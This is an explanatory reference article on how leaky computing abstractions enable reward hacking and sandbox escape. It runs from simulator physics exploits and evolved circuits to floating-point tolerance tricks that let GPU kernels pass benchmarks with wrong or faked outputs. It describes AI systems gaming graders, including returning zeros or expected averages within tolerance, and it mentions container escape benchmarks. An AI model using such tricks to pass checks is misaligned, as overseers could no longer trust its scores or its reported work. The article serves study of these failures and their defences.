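# Leaky computing abstractions as routes to reward hacking and sandbox escape

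## Abstractions, leaks and the two ways AI systems use them

In computing, an abstraction is a simplified description of a system that lets its user ignore how the system works underneath. Someone who saves a document sees a file in a folder, but the disk holds only bits at various places on spinning magnetic platters. A computer consists of layers of abstractions. *Spectre is here to stay* (Mcilroy, Sevcik and colleagues, 2019) describes them as a tower that rests on physics and rises through circuits and processors to operating systems, programming languages and, beyond the single machine, the web. People who work on one layer rarely think about the layer below, and they could get little done if they had to.

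An abstraction leaks when a detail it hides changes what happens, what a program can observe or what gets a score, in a way the abstraction is supposed to rule out. Many leaks are only a nuisance. They matter for AI safety because an AI system's score and its sandbox are also abstractions. AI systems have used leaks in both, to raise a score without doing the task and to reach things outside the sandbox.

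### Spolsky's law and an objection

The programmer Joel Spolsky named leaky abstractions in 2002 in *The Law of Leaky Abstractions*, published on the site Joel on Software. His law states that "All non-trivial abstractions, to some degree, are leaky." His main example is TCP, the protocol that carries web pages and email. TCP runs on top of a simpler protocol, IP, which may lose messages, garble them or deliver them in the wrong order. TCP checks what arrives, has missing pieces sent again and restores the order, so a program can treat the network as a reliable pipe. The abstraction leaks when the cable is cut, because sending things again doesn't help, or when a piece of network equipment is overloaded and everything arrives very slowly.

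*All Abstractions Are Failed Abstractions*, a post on Jeff Atwood's blog Coding Horror, contains an objection to the word "all". The objection is that software for exact arithmetic on very large whole numbers gives the same digits whatever multiplication circuit the processor has, so it hides the circuit completely. This is right about the digits but less clearly right about time, since a long multiplication takes longer than a short one, and how much longer depends on the processor. In several of Spolsky's own examples, too, the result is correct but late. The post's main example also concerns time. A database tool took 827 milliseconds to fetch 48 forum questions in a single request. Fetching the 48 identifiers first and then each question separately looks like more work, but by Atwood's measurements it takes about 404 milliseconds. Whether an abstraction leaks therefore depends on what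 its users need it to hide. Atwood thinks that virtually all good programming abstractions fail somewhere and that programmers should go on using them.

### Agents, graders and sandboxes

An agent is an AI system that acts in steps, for example by running a command, reading the result and choosing the next command. Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning, in which the system attempts a task repeatedly and behaviour that earns a numerical reward becomes more likely. Marking every attempt by hand would be too slow, so a program called the grader scores them. For a coding task, it might run a set of tests and count how many pass. Graders also score attempts in evaluations, which measure a system without training it.

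Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the designer did not intend, without doing the task the score was supposed to measure. NIST, the US standards institute, gave several examples in late 2025. METR, which evaluates AI models, saw models modify the tests or scoring code, or obtain an existing answer. Scale AI, another evaluator, found models looking up benchmark answers online, and performance fell by about 15% when it blocked one site that hosted many of the benchmarks. NIST goes by the evaluator's intent when judging what an evaluation measures, because a score that a model can earn in some other way no longer measures what the evaluator thinks it does. For this purpose, it does not matter to NIST whether the model broke a written rule or understood that it was cheating.

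Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, put the idea into mathematics. They separate the true reward, which stands for what the designer wants, from the proxy reward, which the system actually receives. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Write T(π) for the true reward that a policy π earns on average and P(π) for its proxy reward. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

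P(π′) > P(π) and T(π′) < T(π),

so that switching from π to π′ improves the score and worsens the outcome. Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with three rooms that matter equally. If the robot earns reward only for the attic, then cleaning the attic alone outscores cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen, though it leaves the house dirtier. If it earns reward for the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal exists, even though the reward still ignores the kitchen.

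The other abstraction is the sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the files, programs and networks an agent can reach. NIST's glossary entry for *Sandbox* draws on definitions older than today's agents and refers to untrusted applications, but the idea applies directly to agents. An agent can run code freely inside the sandbox, which confines the effects. Many sandboxes are containers, which are groups of programs that a machine keeps separate from its other programs. All of these programs share one operating-system kernel, the core program that controls memory, files and devices.

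Sandbox escape means reaching something outside the sandbox that its builders meant to keep out of reach. Researchers need a narrower definition to measure it. In *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) put a secret text in a file on the machine that hosts the container, and count an escape only when the model submits exactly that text. An escape may serve a reward hack if the answers are stored outside the sandbox. But an agent can also fool a grader without leaving its sandbox, or leave without gaining any points.

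### Three kinds of leak

A little notation helps in sorting the cases. It is this reference's own device, though parts of it have precedents in computer security.

Let s be the complete low-level state of a machine, including any physical detail that matters. A map f sends each s to a high-level state f(s), which is the machine as the abstraction describes it. Many low-level states share one high-level state. For example, a document is the same wherever its bits are stored on the disk. If a low-level state has no meaning at the higher level, f(s) is "undefined". The abstraction holds as long as f(s) is all that anyone needs to know. It can fail in three ways.

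1. A behaviour leak: once an operation has finished, the machine is in a state s′, and f(s′) differs from what the high-level model predicts.
2. An observation leak: f(s₁) = f(s₂), yet a program on the machine can tell s₁ from s₂.
3. A scoring leak: f(s₁) = f(s₂), yet the grader gives s₁ and s₂ different scores.

Memory is supposed to keep what a program writes to it. A hardware fault such as rowhammer produces a behaviour leak because it flips stored bits without any program writing to them.

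Observation leaks have a formal precedent. Mcilroy and colleagues model a processor as a machine in which each state that programs officially see corresponds to many internal states. Some of these internal states are "fast" and some "slow", depending, for example, on which data the processor has recently used, and a program with a clock can tell them apart. Their proof of concept needs no defect in the processor. A chip can fully meet its specification and still leak, because the specification leaves out timing, which optimisations are designed to change.

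Scoring leaks turn up in ordinary places. A grader that compares files character by character will fail an answer that ends in an extra space, even if it looks identical on screen to one that passes. The same kind of mismatch can work in a system's favour. In reward tampering, which Skalse and colleagues treat as a special case of reward hacking, an agent corrupts the process that produces the reward, for example the memory that stores it. Two runs may leave the task equally undone and differ only in the contents of that memory.

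### A lander with an 8-bit sensor

Suppose a designer wants a simulated lander to land softly. A sensor records the force of impact in 8 bits, which can hold whole numbers from 0 to 255, and the score is 255 minus the reading. The lander has 256 engine settings, one for each whole-number impact from 1 to 256 units. The gentlest landing, with an impact of 1, scores 254. An impact of 200 scores 55, and an impact of 255 scores 0. An impact of 256 does not fit in 8 bits, so the reading wraps round to 0, as an old odometer does, and the hardest crash scores 255, more than any soft landing.

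In the notation above, this is a behaviour leak, because the high-level model predicts a state in which the reading is 256 and the machine reaches one in which it is 0. The grader then rewards the crash while working exactly as its author wrote it. The diagnosis depends on the choice of f. For an engineer whose description of the sensor already included the wrap, nothing would have leaked, and the fault would be a careless scoring rule.

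An optimiser can find the crash without understanding binary numbers or landing. One of the crudest possible searches picks a setting at random, lands, and keeps the setting if it beats the best score so far. Each trial has one chance in 256 of hitting the wrapped setting, so the search needs 256 trials on average and has about a 98% chance of finding the crash within 1,000. It then keeps that setting, because nothing scores higher. A search that only ever moves to a better neighbouring setting will, from nearly every starting point, move towards gentler landings and stop at 254 points. It reaches the crash only if it starts at an impact of 255 or 256. Whether an optimiser finds the leak can therefore depend on how widely it searches.

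Something similar happened in 1997, when a researcher named Feldt tried to evolve a controller that brakes aircraft on a carrier deck. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers who breed programs by random variation and selection, describes the case. Feldt expected a hard problem, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, which raised suspicions about the simulator. A large enough force overflowed the calculation and came out as zero, which the simulation treated as a perfectly gentle stop.

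In the essay *On Seeing Through and Unseeing*, the writer Gwern argues that ignorance is even an advantage here. A person who knows what a brake is for will not think of braking with destructive force, whereas a process that cannot understand the abstraction has to explore how the system actually behaves. That exploration can take many trials, though. If the lander's score went wrong only after three particular settings in a row, random search would need nearly 17 million attempts on average, while a system that could read the simulator's code might need very few.

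The natural fix is a sensor that stops at 255 instead of wrapping. Impacts of 255 and 256 then tie at zero points, and among the 256 fixed settings no worse landing outscores a better one. By the definition of Skalse and colleagues, the score is now unhackable if the lander must use a fixed setting, but not if it can choose between settings at random. A lander that hits with 254 units 49% of the time and 256 units 51% of the time has an average impact of 255.02 and an average reading of 254.51. It outscores a lander that always hits with 255 units, even though it hits slightly harder on average. Skalse and colleagues prove that, in general, when all randomised policies are allowed, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks them the same way the true reward does or if one of the two rewards is constant.

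Engineers wouldn't worry about a half-point difference among terrible landings, which suggests that the definition is too broad. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead defines reward hacking relative to a base policy, such as typical human driving. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under that policy, and reward hacking occurs only when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the base policy's. This is closer to how people use the term, but it requires choosing a base policy.

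### Weird machines

Security researchers study programs that end up in states nobody planned, which they call weird machines. Dartmouth's *What are Weird Machines?* traces the term to a 2009 talk, and Thomas Dullien defined it precisely in 2017. His paper *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* starts with the machine the programmer intended, which has a finite set of states and rules for moving between them. The real program imitates that machine on a real processor. A map from processor states to intended states, the closest published equivalent of f, covers only some processor states. Others are harmless intermediate steps between two intended states. The rest are "weird states", which correspond to nothing the programmer had in mind. Programming errors are probably their most common cause, but hardware faults and corrupted copies of a program also produce them.

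When a program enters a state its rules were not designed for, it keeps applying them. Whoever supplies the input is then, in effect, programming a different, accidental computer, called the weird machine. Dullien describes an exploit as a program for the weird machine that violates a security property of the intended machine.

The paper's main example is a small server that stores secrets and releases each one only for the right password. Dullien writes it twice, once with a plain array and once with linked lists, in which every entry records where to find the next. He assumes an attacker can flip one bit of the server's main memory at any moment. That single bit is enough to obtain a secret from the linked-list version, but Dullien proves that it gives no significant advantage over guessing passwords when the server uses the array. Both versions implement the same intended machine, so nobody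 could tell from the high-level description which one was safe.

### Leaks, bugs and misconfigurations

In the strict sense, a leak comes from a detail that the abstraction leaves out, whereas an ordinary bug is a mistake at the level where the designer was working. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes an example of such a bug. Researchers set an evolutionary program to repair faulty sorting software and tested whether the output was in order. The repaired software always returned an empty list, which passed because the tests did not check whether the numbers were still there. This was reward hacking, but it did not involve a lower layer of the machine.

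A misconfiguration is a boundary that someone has set up wrongly, rather than one that fails despite being set up as intended. NIST's glossary defines it as an incorrect or suboptimal configuration that may lead to vulnerabilities. In the lander's case, the wrapping sensor is a leak, a plus sign in place of a minus sign in the scoring formula would be a bug, and giving the agent permission to edit the score file would be a misconfiguration.

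The borders between these categories are not sharp. One could fairly call Feldt's overflow a leak, because fixed-size numbers behave that way, or a bug, because a careful programmer would have guarded against it. Official usage also varies, and while NIST generally counts both software flaws and misconfigurations as vulnerabilities, one of its own validation programmes distinguishes between the two.

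Published cases often mix the three. The benchmark by Marchand and colleagues includes both containers with excessive privileges and flaws in the operating-system kernel. The July 2026 incident described in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) involved previously unknown software flaws, exposed credentials and a service that many sandboxes shared. This report covers all three because an account confined to strict leaks would omit much of such an incident, and an agent seeking a score can use any open route. The distinction still matters for repairs, since correcting a permission fixes a misconfiguration but not a processor whose timing reveals its hidden state.

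## Physics simulators and evolved circuits

A physics simulator should move simulated bodies the way Newton's laws would move real ones. Researchers use simulators to train robots and evolve virtual creatures because software can run millions of attempts much faster than real machines can. But Newton's laws describe continuous motion, while a simulator calculates the state of the world only at separate moments. The resulting errors can add energy and motion that the laws don't allow. An optimiser scored on speed or height will tend to keep designs or behaviours that exploit these errors.

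Electronic circuits can have the opposite mismatch. A chip's digital description covers only part of its physical behavior, and a search that tests designs on the real chip can exploit the rest.

### Where the extra energy comes from

A simulator runs in short steps. At each one, it works out the forces on every body, updates the velocities and moves the bodies. *Blind Dexterity* (2026), which trains a humanoid robot to handle objects while sensing only its own joints, uses steps of 0.005 seconds. The robot's policy picks a new action every fourth step, or 50 times a second.

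The simplest scheme, the explicit Euler method, treats velocity and force as constant during a step. Take a weight on a frictionless spring. Let x be its distance from the resting point and v its velocity. The spring accelerates the weight by −ω²x, where ω measures how fast it oscillates. A step of length h replaces x and v with

x′ = x + hv and v′ = v − hω²x.

Per unit of mass, the energy of the weight and spring together is E = ½(v² + ω²x²). Putting in the new values gives

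E′ = ½[(v − hω²x)² + ω²(x + hv)²] = (1 + (ωh)²)E,

because the terms containing xv cancel. A real frictionless spring would keep its energy for ever. The simulated one gains energy at every step, wherever the weight is in its swing. With ω = 10 per second and h = 0.01 seconds, the energy grows 1.01 times a step, about 2.7 times in one second and about 21,000 times in ten.

Halving the step reduces the energy growth over one second from a factor of 2.7 to about 1.65. Doubling the speed of oscillation, with the original step, raises it to about 50. Over a time T the energy grows roughly by a factor of exp(ω²hT), so small, fast movements give the largest gains. The simulator can prevent this growth with little extra computation by updating the velocity first and then using the new velocity to move the weight. If the weight starts from rest, its energy then stays within about 5% of the starting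 value in this example and does not drift. In the notation of the previous section, the Euler error is a behaviour leak, because the machine reaches a state with more energy than the laws of mechanics allow.

Contacts between bodies are another source of free energy. Many simulators check for overlaps only at the end of each step. With steps of 0.01 seconds, a foot moving down at 2 metres per second can be 2 centimetres inside the floor before the simulator detects the overlap. The simulator then commonly pushes the two bodies apart with a force that grows with the depth of the overlap, like a spring. A spring of stiffness k compressed by a distance d stores energy ½kd². A real foot would have to do work to compress the floor that far, but the simulated foot met no resistance on the way in, so the push can leave it with more energy than it had before the contact. Doubling the step doubles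 the possible depth and quadruples the energy stored at that depth.

### Creatures that found the errors

In the early 1990s Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks, with small networks controlling their joints. To evolve swimmers, he selected the creatures that travelled fastest. The first version of his simulator used the Euler method, and *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* reports that some creatures reached unrealistic speeds by quickly twitching small body parts. The spring formula also gives the largest gains for fast movements, though it is only a rough guide to jointed bodies in water. The published version of the simulator used a more accurate method that estimates its own error and adjusts the step size accordingly.

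For jumping, Sims rewarded the height of a creature's lowest part. Some creatures struck the corners of two of their own body parts together in a way that triggered a fault in the collision code and threw them into the air. Sims patched that fault as well. *Evolved Virtual Creatures* links to a reel of outtakes showing such "unexpected methods of cheating".

The same collection describes a later case in which the creatures had some influence over the simulator's accuracy. Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots, built from small cells, to move across the ground. To save computing time, the simulator based its time step on the number of cells, with longer steps for smaller bodies. Evolution produced bodies with only a few cells. During the long time steps, their lowest cells sank into the ground undetected. The simulator then pushed the cells back out, and the robots moved along by vibrating.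 The researchers increased the damping at ground contact, raised the minimum body size and changed the rule for setting the time step.

Some of Sims's difficulties came from the score, not from errors in the physics. When the score for walking was average speed over ten simulated seconds, creatures evolved to be tall and stiff and fell over, as real towers can, and some somersaulted to keep going. Sims fixed this by letting each creature collapse before the measurement began. Peter Krcah, who later bred creatures for jumping, had to correct the score twice. The first version measured the height of the centre of gravity, and some creatures evolved into tall, motionless towers. The second measured how far the block that had started lowest rose from the ground. This produced creatures that scored nearly ten times better than earlier jumpers, and Krcah understood how only after watching them.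 They were shaped like a pole with a heavy head, and they tipped over and swung the foot of the pole upwards.

Fixing one fault may also expose another. William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using the physicists' well-tested model of the forces between atoms. The search placed all the atoms at a single point. After the physicists corrected the model, the search violated a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

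The collection's organisers chose its 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions as a kind of "greatest hits". The collection is good evidence that such exploits take many forms, but it cannot show how often they occur.

### Hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams of agents by reinforcement learning to play hide-and-seek in a simulated yard with boxes, ramps and walls. The hiders earned 1 point while all of them were out of sight and lost 1 when a seeker could see any of them. The seekers' score was the reverse. The agents could grab objects and lock them in place, but they got no reward for touching them.

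After about 25 million games, the hiders were building forts out of boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers were using ramps to get in, and 10 million games later the hiders began dragging the ramps to the edge of the yard and locking them there. The researchers expected no further strategies, but after 380 million games in total, the seekers took a box to a locked ramp, climbed from the ramp onto the box and rode it to the fort.

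The simulated agents' movement action applied a force to them whether or not they were on the ground. An agent could therefore grab the box it was standing on and move, carrying the box along, whereas a real person would need something outside the box to push against. This is closer to a design mistake than to a numerical error, since the movement rule worked as written. The opposing team, the hiders, learned to counter the trick by locking every box before building their fort. This was only partly successful, as the hiders' average reward kept falling, which Baker and colleagues attributed to teams of one or two hiders running out of time to lock everything.

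Hiders also fled the play area behind boxes, and agents exploited inaccuracies in the physics engine. The rules did deduct 10 points from agents that strayed too far outside an 18-metre square. OpenAI, where most of the team worked, wrote in its post on the project that agents "quite often" find unintended ways to exploit an environment or its physics engine.

### Learned models of the world

A simulator can also be a world model, a neural network trained on recordings to predict what happens next. In *World Models* (2018), Ha and Schmidhuber built one for a scene from the video game Doom in which monsters throw fireballs at the player. They recorded 10,000 games played at random, trained the network to predict the next moment and whether the player would die, and then trained an agent entirely inside the network's predictions. The score was the number of time steps the agent survived, up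 to 2,100.

In early experiments, the agent found ways of moving that stopped the monsters from firing, or that made fireballs vanish as they formed. These tactics did not work in the real game. The agent had an unusual advantage because it received the network's internal state as part of its input, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory.

As a defence, they made the learned world less predictable. A setting called temperature controls how much randomness goes into each prediction, and they trained agents at five temperatures. They then tested the agents in the real game, where an agent that acts at random survives for 210 steps on average.

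| Temperature | Average score in the learned model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the lowest temperature, the agent scored almost perfectly in the learned game but worse than random in the real one. The high score took little ingenuity, because at that setting the monsters failed to fire whatever the agent did. Raising the temperature added randomness, which made the learned game harder and improved the agent's real score up to a temperature of 1.15. Above that, the learned game became so difficult that the real score dropped again.

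Learned simulators still have this weakness. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) examined world models of a four-legged robot that predicted held-out recordings accurately but were useless for training policies. Policies fell in at most 0.2% of 512 episodes inside the single-network models, but in all 80 episodes outside them. The 10,000 rows of recorded data contained no falls, so the models could not learn what one looks like. The failed policies' imagined states and commands were also 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the training data than those of a policy that worked.

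Errors can also build up inside such a model. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) divides the usual design into three parts: one compresses what the system observes, one predicts the next compressed state, and one turns that state back into an image. Each part can go wrong when it extrapolates, and later parts amplify earlier mistakes. The resulting image may still look plausible, so watching the simulation, which exposed Krcah's somersaulting poles, is a less reliable way to catch errors here.

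### Circuits that use more than their diagram

*An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes a circuit evolved on a real chip instead of in a simulator. The chip was a field-programmable gate array, a grid of small logic cells that an engineer can rewire by loading a string of bits. Thompson used a 10 by 10 corner of the grid, and 1,800 bits specified its entire configuration. The circuit had to tell a 1 kilohertz tone from a 10 kilohertz one, and its score was the difference between its average output voltages for the two. Many people thought this could not be done, because the circuit had no clock and each cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, about 100,000 times faster than the tones vary.

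The search kept a population of 50 circuits and ran for two to three weeks. By about generation 4,100, the best circuit gave a steady 5 volts for one tone and a steady 0 for the other. To find out how it worked, Thompson held cells at constant values and checked whether the circuit still distinguished the tones. Only 32 cells mattered, and a few of these had no connected path to the output. Holding one of them constant severely damaged performance, even though its own output was connected to nothing. Thompson suspected that such cells influenced their neighbours through the power wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

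Each cell is designed to handle only ones and zeros, but the voltage in its transistors can take any value in between, and the score did not penalize circuits for using those values. The circuit therefore depended on conditions that its diagram leaves out. It worked over the range of about 10°C to which it had been exposed during evolution, but when Thompson warmed the chip with a light bulb or cooled it by opening the laboratory windows, the output for one of the tones was no longer steady. Loading the same bits into another part of the same chip cut the best circuit's score by about 7%. This is a scoring leak in the sense of the previous section, because two copies of one digital design received different scores. It was not reward hacking, because the circuit did the task and Thompson had deliberately left the search free to use the physics of the silicon.

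Bird and Layzell's *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* describes a case from 2002 that did involve reward hacking. Layzell wanted a 25-kilohertz oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal on its own. The search could connect ten transistors through a board of programmable switches. Rewarding only the frequency and strength of oscillation had failed because almost no random circuit oscillates, so Layzell rewarded any strong output signal, even noise, and added points for a steady frequency near the target. Ten of the 20 runs produced a genuine oscillator within 1% of the target frequency.

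Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They amplified radio signals from computers in the laboratory, with tracks on the printed circuit board serving as the aerial. The signals stayed regular enough over each 2-millisecond measurement to earn a good score. Layzell had foreseen that circuits might pick up the 50-hertz hum of the British mains, so the scoring rule gave no credit for frequencies at or below 60 hertz, but it included no similar precaution against radio signals.

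The other circuits had odd dependencies too. In earlier experiments, circuits stopped working when Layzell unplugged the oscilloscope that was measuring them, because they were using it as a path to earth. Some oscillators stopped when somebody disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Swapping the transistors for nominally identical ones could shift an oscillator's frequency by as much as 30%. Bird and Layzell also simulated a typical oscillator, including the stray electrical effects they expected in the real circuit, but the simulated version didn't oscillate. They argue that no simulation could have produced the radio, since a programmer has to decide in advance which outside influences can reach the circuit. A list of a system's intended inputs is also limited to the influences that someone chose in advance.

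### Defences

Roboticists usually defend against this with domain randomisation, varying the simulator's settings during training so that a policy cannot rely on their exact values. *ReDex* (2026), a method for training robot hands, varies object dynamics, the strength of the controllers' responses, and the noise in observations and actions. It still corrects the fingers' behaviour on the physical hand afterwards, because surfaces, weights and worn parts differ from the simulated ones.

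Randomisation cannot remove an error that every setting shares. The factor 1 + (ωh)² is greater than 1 for any spring and any step length, so an optimiser could draw energy from an Euler simulator however widely its designers varied the springs. Randomisation also cannot supply physics that the simulator lacks. *PGDG* (2026) tested two-armed robot policies in 40 real trials for each of four tasks, and the object slipping was the most common failure. The simulator treated the cardboard object as rigid, but real cardboard gives way at the surface and its edges become rounded. The training method still beat a simpler one on all four tasks, apparently because its policies had learned to recover from mistakes.

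*Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) tries to cover such omissions by having a neural network disturb the robot's joints during training, as a stand-in for effects that no simulator setting describes. The policies learn to walk in IsaacGym and are then tested in a second simulator, MuJoCo, sometimes with softer ground or altered feet, before they control a real humanoid. Comparing two implementations is a general way to find faults. Here it should expose any trick that depends on how one simulator handles contact, but it will miss effects that both simulators leave out.

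*ConCent* (2026) restricts the policy instead. It extracts the sequence of contacts from one real demonstration and trains the policy to reproduce it, which keeps the policy from exploiting contacts that never happen in reality. But the policy presumably won't find useful contacts that the demonstrator didn't think of.

A test on real hardware is the most direct check, and it would have caught every physically impossible movement in this section. But the evolved radio and the oscillators that needed a soldering iron both scored well on real hardware. Passing on one device in one room is weak evidence that a design will work on other devices or elsewhere. Thompson proposed evolving circuits on about ten chips at once, from different batches and at different temperatures and supply voltages. This is domain randomisation in hardware, and Thompson was hopeful but not certain that it would work.

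### Unintended solutions that are worth keeping

Some people who work with these methods would object to treating every surprise as a fault. Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) reports that algorithms had produced designs that other inventors had already patented, so a search without an engineer's habits can reach results that engineers value. Even a real exploit can help reveal bugs. Feldt's aircraft-brake overflow, for example, led to early work on using evolution to test software.

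The best evidence for this view in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* comes from physical robots. Watson and Ficici evolved small two-wheeled robots to drive towards a light. The textbook solution is to steer with slight corrections to the left and right. Many of the evolved robots instead spun their way to the light, a seemingly inefficient method that still worked at high motor speeds, where the textbook robot could not correct itself quickly enough. Spinning also coped better with differences between individual robots and was less likely to leave them stuck in corners.

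The spinning robots did what Watson and Ficici wanted, and worked under more varied conditions than the expected design. Sims's twitching swimmers would have gone nowhere in real water. The radio is harder to classify. It failed as an oscillator, and Layzell had no use for a circuit whose output stopped when the computers were off. But Bird and Layzell regard it as only the second device to construct a new kind of sensor for itself, after an electrochemical "ear" that Gordon Pask demonstrated in 1958.

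## Floating-point arithmetic

There are infinitely many real numbers between 1 and 2, but a 16-bit format can represent only about a thousand of them, so a program has to round the rest. The rounding errors are usually tiny, and most programmers ignore them. But a search can exploit them, and a grader has to allow for them, so it may also accept wrong answers.

### Rounding, overflow and underflow

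Floating-point numbers resemble scientific notation. Each has a sign, a fixed number of digits and an exponent that sets where the point goes. The standard 32-bit format uses 23 bits for the digits and 8 for the exponent, and the 16-bit format uses 10 and 5. Both have one more digit, a leading 1 that isn't stored.

With eleven binary digits, the 16-bit format can hold every whole number up to 2048, but between 2048 and 4096 it can hold only the even ones. The number 2049 lies exactly halfway between two of these. The usual rule for ties picks the neighbour whose last binary digit is zero, which is 2048. Therefore

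(2048 + 1) + 1 = 2048 + 1 = 2048, but 2048 + (1 + 1) = 2048 + 2 = 2050.

The result of a floating-point sum can depend on how its terms are grouped. Grouping makes no difference in ordinary arithmetic, so this is a behaviour leak. A program that counts by adding ones in 16-bit half precision never gets past 2048. Larger formats have the same problem at larger numbers. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the example of 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which is 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic.

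Overflow happens when a result is too large for the format. The largest 16-bit floating-point number is 65,504, and results well above it become "infinity". Subtracting infinity from infinity gives NaN, short for "not a number". Fixed-size whole numbers have no infinity and often wrap round instead. Feldt's aircraft-braking controller benefited from this kind of overflow, which made its excessive force register as zero. In floating point, the same force would have come out as a huge number or infinity, and a score that penalised force would have ranked the controller last.

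Underflow is the opposite case, a result too close to zero. The standard provides extra, less precise numbers to fill the gap around zero, but some software switches them off and rounds everything in the gap to zero.

### A linear network that was not linear

OpenAI's *Nonlinear computation in deep linear networks* (2017) describes a neural network that computes with underflow. Neural networks normally alternate linear layers, which multiply their inputs by weights and add up the results, with simple nonlinear functions. Without the nonlinear functions, extra layers add nothing on paper. Two linear layers in a row compute

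A₂(A₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (A₂A₁)x + (A₂b₁ + b₂),

which is a single linear layer with different weights.

Some rules of arithmetic fail for floating-point numbers near zero, including the rule that the order of addition doesn't affect the total. Let m be the smallest positive normal 32-bit number, about 10⁻³⁸, and suppose the software replaces any result smaller in magnitude than m with zero. The numbers 2.5m, −1.6m and m should add up to 1.9m. If the software adds the first two first, it gets 0.9m, which becomes zero, so the total is m. If it starts with the last two, it gets −0.6m, which also becomes zero, so the total is 2.5m.

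The network classified handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image dataset. It had 784 inputs, one for each pixel, followed by two layers of 512 units and ten outputs, with no nonlinear functions in between. It divided the values by 2¹²⁵ to bring them close to m, then scaled the output back up. Backpropagation, the usual training method, calculates how each weight affects the score from formulas that leave out the rounding. OpenAI therefore trained the network with evolution strategies, which try random changes to the weights and use the resulting scores to estimate which way to adjust them.

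With backpropagation, the linear network reached 94% accuracy on the training images and 92% on the test images. With evolution strategies and values close to m, it reached over 99% and 96.7%. OpenAI attributes the improvement to the rounding. The post gives no result for evolution strategies with values of ordinary size, which would have separated the effect of the rounding from that of the training method. However, a better training method alone would still have produced a linear classifier.

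This is a clear case of a search using a leak that a method based on the formulas could not detect. It was not reward hacking, because the network did recognise digits and its designers had deliberately moved it into the range where arithmetic fails.

### How a tolerance accepts a wrong answer

A graphics processor splits a long sum among many threads, which may add the terms in a different order from the reference program. Two correct programs can then disagree in the last few digits. A grader that demanded exact equality would fail one of them, so graders usually accept an output y′ in place of the reference y if

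|y′ − y| ≤ a + r|y|,

where a is an absolute tolerance and r a relative one.

KernelBench, a widely used benchmark, asks AI models to write fast GPU kernels, which are small programs that run on a graphics processor. It sets both tolerances to 0.0001 for 32-bit work and 0.01 for 16-bit work. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (Agarwal, Garg and Singhal, 2026) reports that an output of all zeros passes on 4 of 60 problems at the 16-bit tolerance and on 2 at the 32-bit tolerance. One of these problems is softmax, which turns each row of numbers into positive fractions that add up to 1. Each row here has 393,216 entries, so a typical fraction is about 0.0000025, four thousand times smaller than the 16-bit tolerance.

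Two GPU kernels in Agarwal and colleagues' own results passed in this way. One divided each row into blocks of 1,024 entries and made every block add up to 1, so the whole row added up to 384 instead of 1. A typical entry was about 0.001, which is 384 times too large but still within the tolerance. They considered this their best result for two days. The other kernel wrote only 0.3% of its output and appeared to run 283 times faster than the baseline. They investigated only because such a speedup is physically impossible for an operation limited by memory bandwidth. Nobody had trained the models to raise this score, so both cases may have been simple mistakes, but training on the score would still reinforce them.

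A program can also calculate at lower precision than the task specifies, for example by working in 16 bits and converting the result to 32 bits at the end. In *SOL-ExecBench*, a benchmark from the chip maker NVIDIA, Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) detected this exploit in 6.4% of submissions, more often than any other. Using lower precision isn't always cheating, since some problems don't need all 32 bits. Lin and colleagues allow it if the inputs and outputs keep their formats and the result meets a tight tolerance.

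*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal et al., 2026) classifies 15 publicly reported KernelBench exploits, three of which rely on the statistics of the test inputs. Some tasks ask for the average of many random numbers. The average of a million independent draws with a standard deviation of 1 typically lies within about 0.001 of its expected value, so a program can return the expected value, or average a small sample, and stay within a tolerance of 0.01. The third exploit relies on the correct answers always being close to zero. The tolerance is meant to allow for rounding errors, but these programs use it to pass with answers that are inaccurate for other reasons.

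*Kernel Contracts* (2026) describes work by Lange and colleagues at Sakana AI, who found GPU kernels that passed KernelBench's checks with fake speedups of 50 to 120 times. According to the paper, some of these kernels had stored the outputs for particular inputs, and such kernels can fail silently on other inputs of the same kind.

### Stricter checks

The simplest fix is to compare the error with the size of the correct answer. Agarwal and colleagues divide the overall size of the error by the overall size of the reference output, and reject results of 2% or more. An output of zeros then has an error of 100%, however small the correct values are. They also check how much of the output the program wrote, and whether it meets conditions that any correct answer must meet, such as softmax rows adding up to 1. Any one of these checks catches both of their faulty GPU kernels. But relative errors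 need care when the correct answer is close to zero. In an earlier version of their test, a badly chosen lower limit made three correct programs look wrong by a factor of 10¹¹.

A relative-error check also won't stop a program that returns the expected average, unless that average is close to zero. Varying the inputs is more useful, because a constant that suits one input distribution will be wrong for another. *CompoundingKernel* (2026), a system that writes and improves GPU kernels, reruns each kernel on sizes that the benchmark never uses and on inputs with extreme or structured values.

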